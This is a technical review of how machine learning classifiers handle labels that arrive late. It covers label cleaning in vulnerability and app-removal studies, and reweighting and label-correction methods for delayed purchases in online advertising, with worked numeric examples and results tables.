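The 2022 study by Croft and colleagues is the most direct test of cleaning on late labels, though it is now mainly of historical interest because its models are old. It covers 22 releases of the Firefox browser. The researchers spent about 100 hours tracing vulnerabilities to files. They counted 443 that Mozilla had reported by the next release, 474 that developers had fixed without a security notice, and 1,341 that were already in the code but were not discovered until later releases.

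Faults in checking input stayed hidden for 26 days on average, while "use after free" memory errors stayed hidden for 246 days. The hidden vulnerabilities were in different parts of the program from the reported ones, so the labeling errors did not depend only on the true class.

For each test, the researchers trained a classifier on the reported vulnerabilities of one release, tuned it on the next and tested it on the one after that. They also trained a classifier with all the labels they had found later, to set a target for the cleaning methods.

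| Training data | AUC | Recall on all known vulnerabilities | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.704 | 0.578 | 0.027 |
| Confident learning, flagged files removed | 0.717 | 0.534 | 0.030 |
| Confident learning, flagged files relabelled | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.030 |
| Reliable negatives, doubtful files removed | 0.734 | 0.594 | 0.032 |
| Reliable negatives, doubtful files relabelled by a first classifier | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.030 |
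| Later labels | 0.886 | 0.730 | 0.100 |

The best method closed 38% of the AUC gap between using the uncleaned labels and using the later labels. Confident learning did not significantly change AUC, but it lowered recall.

Some of the smaller gains may not come from cleaning. Croft and colleagues also tried dividing every predicted probability by a constant, which can't affect AUC, yet they report an AUC of 0.733 for that method and 0.704 for the baseline. The difference must come from something else, such as different settings or a different split of the training data. Removing doubtful files gave a gain of almost the same size, so only the 0.773 result shows a clearly larger gain.

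The methods were poor at finding the hidden vulnerabilities themselves. Confident learning flagged 11% of the files with a known hidden vulnerability, and only 4.1% of the files it flagged had one. The search for reliable negatives left 56% of the files with a known hidden vulnerability among the doubtful files, but these made up only 2.9% of the doubtful files. They would make up roughly 0.9% of files picked at random. The true percentages of flagged and doubtful files that are vulnerable are probably somewhat higher, since some may contain flaws that nobody has found yet.

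It is therefore surprising that relabelling helped so much. The extra positives may have helped by making the classes more balanced. Croft and colleagues tested this by duplicating the reported positives. This did not raise AUC, but copies add no variety. A better control would have relabelled the same number of files at random.

### Tests on other kinds of label error

There is little direct evidence on late labels, because Firefox is a single program and the newer tests mostly concern other kinds of error. Cleaning works well when the errors are random. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) removed flagged examples in 22 settings with noisy labels, and accuracy rose in all of them, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Removing the same number of examples at random changed accuracy by less than two points. The paper's method and confident learning did equally well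 in the 11 settings where both were tested.

Results are much weaker when errors depend on what a case looks like. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) checked confident learning against a human review of 40,000 scanned pages, of which 11.8% had a wrong or doubtful label. Across eleven models, the method found only 10.5% to 22.8% of these labels, and 40% to 57% of the labels it flagged were wrong or doubtful. The most accurate model found the fewest errors. Ranking the pages for inspection was more useful. Among the 4,719 most suspicious pages, 35% to 40% had a wrong or doubtful label, about three times the rate in a random sample.

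The models had probably learned many of the errors. Across the whole collection, reviewers relabelled 3,878 pages that had been labelled as letters, and 3,253 of those were really memos. A model trained on thousands of such pages will tend to classify similar memos as letters, so its predictions will match the wrong labels. Similarly, a fraud model that has learned to classify slowly reported frauds as legitimate won't flag them for cleaning.

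*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) likewise found that popular methods for training on noisy labels can fail when the errors come from degraded inputs, even though they work when annotators make errors at a similar rate. A good result on random errors is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on late labels.

The closest recent case to late labels is in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026), which uses 870,514 apps labelled as removed from the store or still present. A spam app that Google has not yet caught counts as still present, much as an unreported fraud counts as legitimate. The "removed" label is also unreliable, because some developers withdraw their apps voluntarily. The researchers flagged apps that were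 unusual for their class, apps whose nearest neighbours mostly had the other label, and apps that a simple model classified differently from their label. They then removed each set from the training data.

| Apps removed from the training data | Number | Change in AUC (0.791 without cleaning) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by all three methods | 5,288 | −0.001 |
| Unusual for their class | 30,430 | −0.003 |
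| Neighbours disagree | 162,690 | −0.006 |
| Simple model disagrees | 185,451 | −0.023 |

Dobles Montalvan and colleagues suggest that the flagged sets included the difficult apps from which the classifier learns where the classes divide, as in the bank example. They also point out that the test labels contain the same kinds of error, which could hide a real improvement.

To test whether the flagged labels were wrong, they trained a model only on apps that all three methods had flagged. Its AUC on the test set was 0.25, which they interpret as a sign of systematic label errors. But two of the three methods flag apps because their labels contradict the general pattern, so a model trained on those apps would learn the pattern backwards even if every label were correct.

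Their comparison with outside evidence is more informative. They used two malware scanners to find apps whose labels were probably right. Among removed apps, flags were only 0.43 times as common in those the scanners strongly confirmed as in the whole group, so many of the flagged removals may have been voluntary withdrawals. The flags seemed uninformative for apps still in the store, which are the ones that matter for late labels. After an adjustment for age, flagged apps were about as common among apps the scanners found harmless as among the rest. This isn't conclusive because a malware scanner wouldn't recognise ordinary spam.

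### Why the test set needs different treatment

A classifier's own predictions should never decide which labels are removed from its test set. In the bank's earlier test, 770 of the 1,250 flagged payments counted as false positives. If the bank treats all 770 as label errors and deletes them, measured precision rises from 0.384 to 1, although true precision is still 0.64. The same deletion would also raise measured precision to 1 for a classifier that flagged payments at random.

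Cleaning with a similar classifier has the same effect, but milder, because similar classifiers make many of the same mistakes. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues therefore flagged apps with a different type of model from the one they were evaluating, and did not change the test set.

A model can also make wrong test labels look right. In *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) replaced correct labels in both the training and test data with real mistakes by human annotators. As they added more of these mistakes, the model's score on the altered test labels rose while its performance on the correct labels fell, because the model had learned the mistakes.

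Human review is safer. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) had people check the test labels that confident learning flagged, and set aside those they couldn't agree on. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) recommends relabelling the evaluation data before relabelling any training data.

But the choice of which cases to review can still bias the result. Suppose investigators check the bank's 770 disagreements and correctly identify the 320 unreported frauds. Precision is then correct, at 800 / 1,250, or 0.64. But recall is calculated as 800 / 920, or 0.87, instead of 0.80, because the check did not include the 80 unreported frauds that the classifier missed. If another classifier caught those 80, they would still be counted as false positives. The bank should therefore also check a random sample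 of the payments that the classifier did not flag, and weight the results as for any other selective check.

### Checking a cleaning method against later labels

Many studies lack the true labels needed to check whether the negatives they flagged were wrong. *Automatic Data Labeling for Software Vulnerability Prediction Models* (2024), for example, had none for its automatically labelled data, so it could report only how cleaning affected the final predictions. When true labels are late rather than missing, the evaluator can check the flags once the labels arrive.

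As in the two-snapshot test, the bank would run the cleaning method on a year-old label snapshot and count how many of the flagged payments have since proved fraudulent. In the example with three kinds of payment, 236 of the 746 flagged payments (32%) proved fraudulent, compared with 1.9% of the assumed negatives that the method did not flag. If only half of the late reports had arrived, these figures would be about 16% and 0.9%. Both would be too low, but the fraud rate would still be about 17 times higher among flagged payments than among the rest. The bank should also compare the share of frauds the method flags among those reported after two months and those reported after ten, since a method that finds only the earlier ones would leave the worst label errors uncorrected.

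To see whether cleaning improves the classifier, the bank can train four versions on the old snapshot:

- one without cleaning
- one with cleaning
- one after removing the same number of assumed negatives at random
- one with the labels known today.

It would then score all four versions on more recent, uncleaned payments whose labels are final. The comparison must allow each version the same number of alerts. In the example, both classifiers catch the same 590 frauds when each may flag 1,100 payments, even though cleaning seemed to more than double recall at a threshold of 0.5.

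This test can be unreliable if the developer chooses a method's settings using labels that nobody had at the time. Wang and colleagues compared 17 algorithms for positive and unlabelled data, some of which select reliable negatives, and found that none was best overall. In one test on photographs, a method called Holistic-PU had an accuracy of 82% when the researchers chose its settings using true labels. Its accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, when they could use only recorded positives and unlabelled cases.

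## Reweighting training data for outcomes still to come

Reweighting keeps every label, unlike cleaning, which involves finding individual negatives that are wrong. The developer changes how much each case counts in training so that the data as a whole match the final outcomes. Researchers have developed reweighting methods mainly in online advertising, where a click counts as negative until somebody reports a purchase.

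Many advertisers pay only for purchases, so an advertising company bases its bids on the predicted chance that a click leads to a purchase. If a purchase is worth $20 to the company and 10% of clicks lead to one, a click is worth $2. If only 60% of those purchases have been recorded when the classifier is trained, it learns to predict a 6% chance, and the company bids as if a click were worth $1.20. The company therefore needs accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking.

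Yasui, Morishita and colleagues (2020) found in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* that half of the purchases in the public Criteo data came more than a day after the click, and 13% came more than two weeks after. By the time the labels are complete, many of the advertising campaigns have changed.

### Modelling whether and when a purchase comes

Olivier Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, trained two models together. One estimates p, the chance that a click ever leads to a purchase, and the other estimates how long the purchase takes. The delay model assumes an exponential distribution with a rate λ that depends on the click's features, so the average delay is 1/λ. Each click then contributes one of two terms to the likelihood, the quantity that training maximises:

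- purchase after d days: p × λe^(−λd)
- no purchase after t days: 1 − p + pe^(−λt)

The second term is the chance that the shopper will never buy plus the chance that the shopper will buy but hasn't yet. Suppose p is 0.10 and the average delay is five days. After one day without a purchase, the chance of a later purchase is still 0.082 / 0.982, or 8.3%, so the click provides almost no evidence either way. After 20 days the chance is 0.2%, and the click is practically a confirmed negative. After training, the developer keeps the purchase model and discards the delay model.

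Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, point out that the method's likelihood has no simple solution and is slow to maximise. They propose fitting an ordinary classifier first and then adjusting it for the share of purchases that should have arrived by each click's age.

The exponential curve can also be a poor fit. According to Yasui and colleagues, 30% of the Criteo purchases came within an hour. Under an exponential curve, 30% of the remaining purchases would then come in each later hour, so more than 99.9% would come within a day, but only half did. Letting the rate vary between clicks improves the fit but doesn't account for daily cycles in shopping. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) add in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* that delays differ between advertisers, change over time and often follow no standard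 curve.

### Weighting the clicks in a snapshot

Yasui and colleagues avoid choosing a curve. They train an ordinary classifier on the snapshot but give each click a weight. For clicks with features x, let p be the true chance of a purchase, P(y = 1 | x), and let s be the chance that a purchase is already on record, P(recorded positive | x). The weights are

recorded positives: p / s

all other clicks: (1 − p) / (1 − s)

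Suppose a snapshot contains 10,000 similar clicks, of which 1,000 will lead to a purchase and 600 already have. Then p, the eventual purchase rate, is 0.10, and s, the rate recorded so far, is 0.06. Each recorded purchase gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.06, or 1.667, and each other click gets 0.90 / 0.94, or 0.957. The 600 recorded purchases now count as 1,000 and the other 9,400 clicks as 9,000, which are the correct totals.

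The proof that this works takes one line. Training minimises a loss, a penalty that is larger the further a prediction is from the label. Let L₁ be the loss on a click if its label is positive, and L₀ the loss if its label is negative. A share s of the clicks with features x are recorded as positive and a share 1 − s as negative, so their expected weighted loss is

s × (p / s) × L₁ + (1 − s) × [(1 − p) / (1 − s)] × L₀ = pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀

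The right-hand side is the expected loss with the true labels. Averaging over all x extends this equality to the whole data set, as long as the mix of features is the same in training and in use. With enough data, the classifier that minimises the weighted loss therefore also minimises the loss with the true labels.

Both weights can be written with quantities from earlier sections. A recorded positive has weight 1/c because s = cp, where c is the completeness for these clicks. The other clicks have weight 1 − b, where b is the share of hidden positives among them.

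The weights have to vary with the features, even when c doesn't. Suppose the 10,000 clicks are of three kinds, with the same numbers as the three kinds of payment in the section on cleaning:

| Kind of click | Clicks | Eventual purchases | On record | Weight of recorded purchases | Weight of other clicks | Weighted share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product already in basket | 300 | 270 | 162 | 1.667 | 0.217 | 90% |
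| Shopper has visited before | 800 | 320 | 192 | 1.667 | 0.789 | 40% |
| First visit | 8,900 | 410 | 246 | 1.667 | 0.981 | 4.6% |

These weights restore the true share of purchases for each kind of click. If the developer gave every click without a recorded purchase the average weight of 0.957, the classifier would learn a 67% chance of purchase for basket clicks, when the true chance is 90%.

The formula seems circular, because p is what the classifier is supposed to learn. Yasui and colleagues get around this by going back to an earlier snapshot. Suppose the developer trains on 31 July and chooses 24 July as the earlier date:

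1. Keep only the clicks made before 24 July.
2. Among those with a purchase on record by 31 July, train a model to predict whether the purchase was already on record on 24 July. This estimates c for a click of any age.
3. Among those without a purchase on record on 24 July, train a second model to predict whether there was still none on 31 July. This estimates 1 − b.
4. Apply both models to all the clicks in the training data, using their ages on 31 July.

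The procedure treats the labels of 31 July as final, although a click on 23 July has had only eight days to lead to a purchase. It therefore misses the slowest purchases, which makes c too high and the weights too weak. Yasui and colleagues tried gaps of one to seven days between the two dates and found the results stable, but even the longest gap was much shorter than the 30 days Criteo allows for a purchase.

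### When the delay estimate is wrong

If the developer assumes the wrong completeness c, the classifier learns the wrong probabilities. Suppose c is really 0.6 and basket clicks have a 90% chance of leading to a purchase. If the developer assumes 0.75, the classifier learns a chance of 72%. If the developer assumes 0.5, the formulas imply a chance of 108%, and the basket clicks labeled as non-purchases get a negative weight.

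Errors that differ between products can change the ranking, while an error that is the same for every click mostly doesn't. Suppose 10% of clicks on both sofas and phone chargers lead to a purchase, but the snapshot contains only 30% of the sofa purchases and 90% of the charger purchases. Without weights, the classifier learns a 3% chance of purchase for sofas and 9% for chargers. With a single c of 0.6 for the share of purchases recorded, it learns 5% and 15%, which is right on average but still ranks chargers far above sofas. Getting 10% for both requires separate estimates of c, 0.3 for sofas and 0.9 for chargers.

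Weighting also fails when no purchases of a given kind have been recorded yet, because there is nothing to weight up. The classifier then learns that such clicks never lead to a purchase. Very low completeness causes a milder form of this problem. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new sofa clicks will lead to a purchase, but only 2% of those purchases come within the first hour. After an hour, the developer expects two recorded purchases, each with a weight of 50. The weighted total averages 100, but its standard deviation is 70, and there is a 13% chance that no purchases have been recorded.

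A two-snapshot test would reveal a mistake in the weights, but applying the same weights to the validation data won't, because the error then affects both training and validation.

### Adding a record when the purchase arrives

Some systems learn continuously from a stream and don't store examples until their labels arrive. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) studies such a system at Twitter. It predicted whether a user would click on a video advertisement, so the delay was between seeing the advertisement and clicking on it. The system immediately recorded every case as negative, and if the user clicked later, it added a duplicate record with a positive label.

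The same method would turn the 10,000 shopping clicks into 10,000 negative records and, eventually, 1,000 positive ones. The share of positive records is p / (1 + p), or 9.1%, instead of 10%. Dividing the true shares by the recorded ones gives weights of

positive records: p ÷ [p / (1 + p)] = 1 + p

negative records: (1 − p) ÷ [1 / (1 + p)] = (1 − p)(1 + p)

Here the weights are 1.1 and 0.99. Because p is unknown, Ktena and colleagues use the classifier's current prediction in its place and prove that training still pushes that prediction towards the true value. They also tried a simpler correction, in which they train the classifier without weights and convert its output afterwards. If the classifier learns a share of 0.091, the corrected probability is 0.091 / (1 − 0.091), or 0.10.

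A system can also wait briefly before it adds a click to the training data, which reduces false negatives but makes the data less fresh. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* discusses this trade-off. If g is the share of purchases that come after the wait, a positive record has weight 1 + gp and a negative record has weight (1 − p)(1 + gp) / (1 − p + gp). With no wait, g is 1 and these become the weights of Ktena and colleagues. If the wait catches 60% of purchases, g is 0.4.

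| Method | Positive records | Negative records | Weights | Weighted totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted snapshot | 600 | 9,400 | 1.667 and 0.957 | 1,000 and 9,000 |
| Duplicates, no wait | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.1 and 0.99 | 1,100 and 9,900 |
| Duplicates after a short wait | 1,000 | 9,400 | 1.04 and 0.996 | 1,040 and 9,360 |

All three methods make purchases one tenth of the weighted total, but the duplicates do so only after every purchase has arrived. Until then, the system uses late purchases from older clicks in place of those still to come from new ones. This works while traffic is steady. Suppose a shop gets 10,000 clicks a day, of which 10% lead to a purchase, half on the same day and half on the next. Each day then adds 10,000 negative records and 1,000 positive ones. If traffic suddenly triples, the first day adds 30,000 negative records but only 2,000 positive ones (1,500 from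 new clicks and 500 from the day before), and the classifier learns a purchase probability of 6.7% instead of 10%.

*Real Negatives Matter* (2021) identifies another source of bias. The weights rely on the mix of features in the stream matching the true mix, but duplicate records change the stream's mix. A basket click produces 1.9 records on average and a first visit only 1.05, so basket clicks have too much influence on training.

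### Correcting the label instead of the weight

A developer can also replace the negative label with an estimate. The ULC method of Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023) uses a second model to correct the labels of clicks without a recorded purchase. If that model estimates a probability b that such a click will lead to a later purchase, the click counts in training as b of a positive and 1 − b of a negative. Recorded purchases keep a weight of 1. In the example of 10,000 similar clicks, b is 400 / 9,400, so the 9,400 clicks without a recorded purchase add 400 positives to the 600 on record.

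The expected loss is again correct if b is correct:

sL₁ + (1 − s)[bL₁ + (1 − b)L₀] = pL₁ + (1 − p)L₀

because (1 − s)b, the share of clicks with a hidden purchase, equals p − s.

Label correction does not need large weights, and it can work even when the new data contains no purchases of a certain kind yet. For example, if 10% of older sofa clicks led to a purchase, each new sofa click can count as a tenth of a positive from the start. But if shoppers have since lost interest in sofas, the corrected labels will not reflect the drop.

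### Results before 2025

The older experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they show why it matters how a study measures its gains. Yasui and colleagues trained on seven overlapping three-week periods of Criteo clicks and tested on the day after each period. They followed the test clicks for 30 days, so the test labels were mature. Their main measure was log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. Unlike AUC, log loss gets worse if the probabilities are all too high or too low.

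| Method | Log loss | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.408 | 0.635 |
| Chapelle's delay model | 0.399 | 0.648 |
| Weighting | 0.393 | 0.648 |

Weighting had a significantly lower log loss than the delay model but ranked the clicks no better. It also took about 2 hours to train on all seven periods, compared with 140 hours for the delay model.

Among three campaigns from an advertising company, the only significant improvement was in the one that allowed seven days for a purchase, rather than three days or one. Yasui and colleagues then ran a 14-day live trial on that campaign, covering about a million displayed advertisements. Weighting increased purchases by 31% and spending by 28%. The cost per purchase fell by 2%, which was not significant. The unweighted classifier had predicted too few purchases and bid too little, so much of the gain may have come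 from higher bids. Multiplying all of the unweighted classifier's predictions by a constant might have had a similar effect.

Ktena and colleagues found no benefit from weighting on the Criteo data, where log loss was 0.401 with weighting and 0.396 without any correction. With the simpler correction it was also 0.396. The uncorrected classifier had an advantage because it learned from the original data set, without the added false negatives, so the comparison shows how close the corrections come to training on good labels.

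Their results on Twitter's own data were much better. When they trained a neural network on 668 million displayed advertisements, weighting reduced log loss from 0.595 to 0.557, but the area under the precision–recall curve rose only from 0.587 to 0.593. In a one-week live trial, revenue per thousand requests rose by 55% and the rate of paid clicks by 23%. The trial ignored advertisers' budgets when choosing which advertisements to show, so the gain in normal use would probably have been smaller. The test labels were also not fully mature, because the researchers waited at most nine hours for clicks, and some came as much as a day later.

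Another method undid the earlier negative record whenever a positive outcome arrived. It did as well as weighting in the offline test, but in the live trial training became unstable after two days.

### Refunds and repeat purchases

Two benchmarks from 2026, both based on advertising in the Taobao shopping app, cover outcomes that a single late label can't describe. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies net conversions, which are purchases that the customer keeps. An early negative label can be wrong because the customer buys later, and an early positive label can be wrong because the customer later gets a refund. The paper's method, TESLA, estimates the probabilities of a purchase and of a refund separately, each with its own weights, and multiplies the purchase probability by 1 minus the refund probability.

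Before building TESLA, they used a simpler classifier to test whether separating the two chances helps:

| What the classifier predicts | AUC | Predicted net purchases / actual |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases and refunds separately | 0.7525 | 1.04 |
| Net purchases directly | 0.7514 | 1.24 |

The separation hardly changed the ranking but reduced overprediction from 24% to 4%. Luo and colleagues report that TESLA then beat the best existing method by 12.4 percentage points on a relative measure of AUC. Such measures usually express a gain as a share of the gap between a classifier with no correction and one trained on the final labels, and that gap may be small. It was 0.0073 in a 2026 test on the Criteo data, so 12.4 points there would be an AUC gain of less than 0.001.

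The labels may not be final either. In their analysis of the data, Luo and colleagues allow six days for a purchase and any refund, but they note that refunds can come weeks later, so some purchases counted as kept may have been refunded afterwards.

*Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) predicts how much money a shopper will spend in the seven days after a click. The data contain 7.16 million clicks that led to at least one purchase, and 54% of these led to more than one. Only 40% of the money was spent immediately, and more than 60% had been spent after one day. Changing a click's weight can't correct an amount that is too low, so the method corrects the label by estimating the final amount from what the shopper has spent so far. It improved accuracy by 2.19% and AUC by 0.86% over existing methods.

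They also compared a classifier that learned from each purchase as it happened with one that waited seven days for the final amount and updated once a day. The first ranked better with fresh but incomplete labels, with an AUC of 0.8165 against 0.8055. But AUC doesn't measure whether the predicted amounts were too low, and the two classifiers also differed in how often they updated.

### Comparisons on mature labels

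In *TWICE*, Li, Sha and colleagues (July 2026) retested many of these methods on the Criteo data and on 174 million clicks from a company's own advertising data. Every test click had a full 30 days of follow-up. The uncorrected classifier learned from each click once, an hour after it happened. For comparison, they trained another classifier on the final labels, which no real system could have had at the time.

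| Method | Criteo AUC | Criteo log loss | Company AUC | Company log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.8353 | 0.3996 | 0.9076 | 0.02545 |
| Chapelle's delay model | 0.8366 | 0.3970 | 0.9090 | 0.02536 |
| Weighting (Yasui and colleagues) | 0.8378 | 0.3950 | 0.9114 | 0.02494 |
| Label correction (ULC) | 0.8392 | 0.3928 | 0.9145 | 0.02457 |
| TWICE | 0.8413 | 0.3901 | 0.9185 | 0.02385 |
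| Final labels | 0.8426 | 0.3890 | 0.9226 | 0.02368 |

On the Criteo data, weighting closed 43% of the gap in log loss, label correction closed 64% and TWICE closed 90%. Weighting was designed for retraining on a snapshot with clicks of many ages, so a test on a stream of new clicks may understate its benefit. All the corrections also improved AUC, though using the final labels would have added only 0.0073 on the Criteo data.

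Like Chapelle's model, TWICE separates whether a purchase happens from when it happens, but it doesn't assume that delays follow an exponential curve. It uses a short window of one hour, after which a click enters training, and a long window of 30 days, within which a purchase counts. The classifier predicts the chance of a purchase within 30 days, and TWICE multiplies this by the estimated share of purchases that come within the first hour. Training compares the result with whether a purchase came in that hour. Later purchases update only the estimate of the delays.

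Estimates of purchase delays based on arriving purchases must be corrected for changes in traffic. Suppose half of all purchases come on the day of the click and half exactly a week later, and the number of clicks has doubled since last week. If 100 of today's purchases come from today's clicks, only 50 come from last week's. Same-day purchases seem to make up 67% of the total instead of 50%. TWICE corrects for this by comparing the purchases at each delay with the number clicks of that age should eventually produce. Without this correction, AUC on the Criteo data fell from 0.8413 to 0.8397.

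TWICE helped mostly with slow purchases. Its AUC was higher than the next best method's by 0.0001 for purchases made within an hour and by 0.004 for those made after more than two weeks.

Li, Sha and colleagues also ran an eight-day live trial on 10% of the traffic in Kwai's advertising system, and they waited for the full 30-day window before counting the results. TWICE increased purchases by 2.1% and revenue by 1.9% over the existing system, which already used a form of weighting. The ratio of predicted to actual purchases rose from 0.961 to 0.990. This is better evidence than the earlier live trials because the baseline was stronger and the labels were mature. But predictions were about 3% higher relative to actual purchases, so higher bids may again explain part of the gain.

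### How much of the gain is calibration

A November 2026 comparison suggests that a very simple adjustment can achieve most of the improvement in log loss. *MTL-MHOL* (Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) used a different Criteo data set, of displayed advertisements, allowed up to 12 days for a purchase, and scored predictions against mature labels. The paper's own method divides the 12 days into four periods and estimates the chance of a purchase in each, so a recent case can help train the estimates for earlier periods before the later ones end. It also learns to predict clicks, which are more common than purchases.

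| Method | Log loss | Average error in purchase rate (true rate about 4.9%) | Area under precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 0.1362 | 3.4 points | 0.451 |
| Weighting | 0.1221 | 0.5 points | 0.458 |
| Four periods only | 0.1222 | 0.3 points | 0.443 |
| Click prediction only | 0.1350 | 3.2 points | 0.465 |
| Four periods and click prediction | 0.1215 | 0.3 points | 0.465 |

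Weighting and the four periods greatly improved the probabilities but had little effect on the ranking. The two versions that also learned to predict clicks produced the best rankings, and one of them did not correct for delay.

The researchers then shifted all the plain network's predictions by one constant on the log-odds scale, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Log loss fell from 0.1362 to 0.1216, slightly better than weighting and almost equal to the best method. They call this an optimistic result because they chose the constant using final labels from the last day of training, which a real system wouldn't have had yet.

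The plain network's predictions were too high because its training data included recent cases only if they had already led to a purchase. The study doesn't compare weighting with leaving out every recent case, so it shows that weighting is better than a biased selection of cases, but not that it is better than waiting for the outcomes.

Tejera Vicente and colleagues argue that weighting helps only when a meaningful share of the training labels are wrong at the cutoff. As c approaches 1, both weights approach 1 and the correction disappears. The team didn't test weighting on its two other data sets, where all purchases came within a day and fewer than 1% of the training cases still lacked a final label. Yasui and colleagues found a significant gain only in the campaign with the longest window, which supports the argument.

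The harm from late labels depends on the share of purchases still missing, not the share of all labels that are wrong. In the company data that Li, Sha and colleagues used, only 0.64% of clicks led to a purchase, so late purchases could make at most 0.64% of the labels wrong. Even so, training on the final labels reduced log loss by 7%, compared with 2.7% on the Criteo data, where 23% of clicks led to a purchase.
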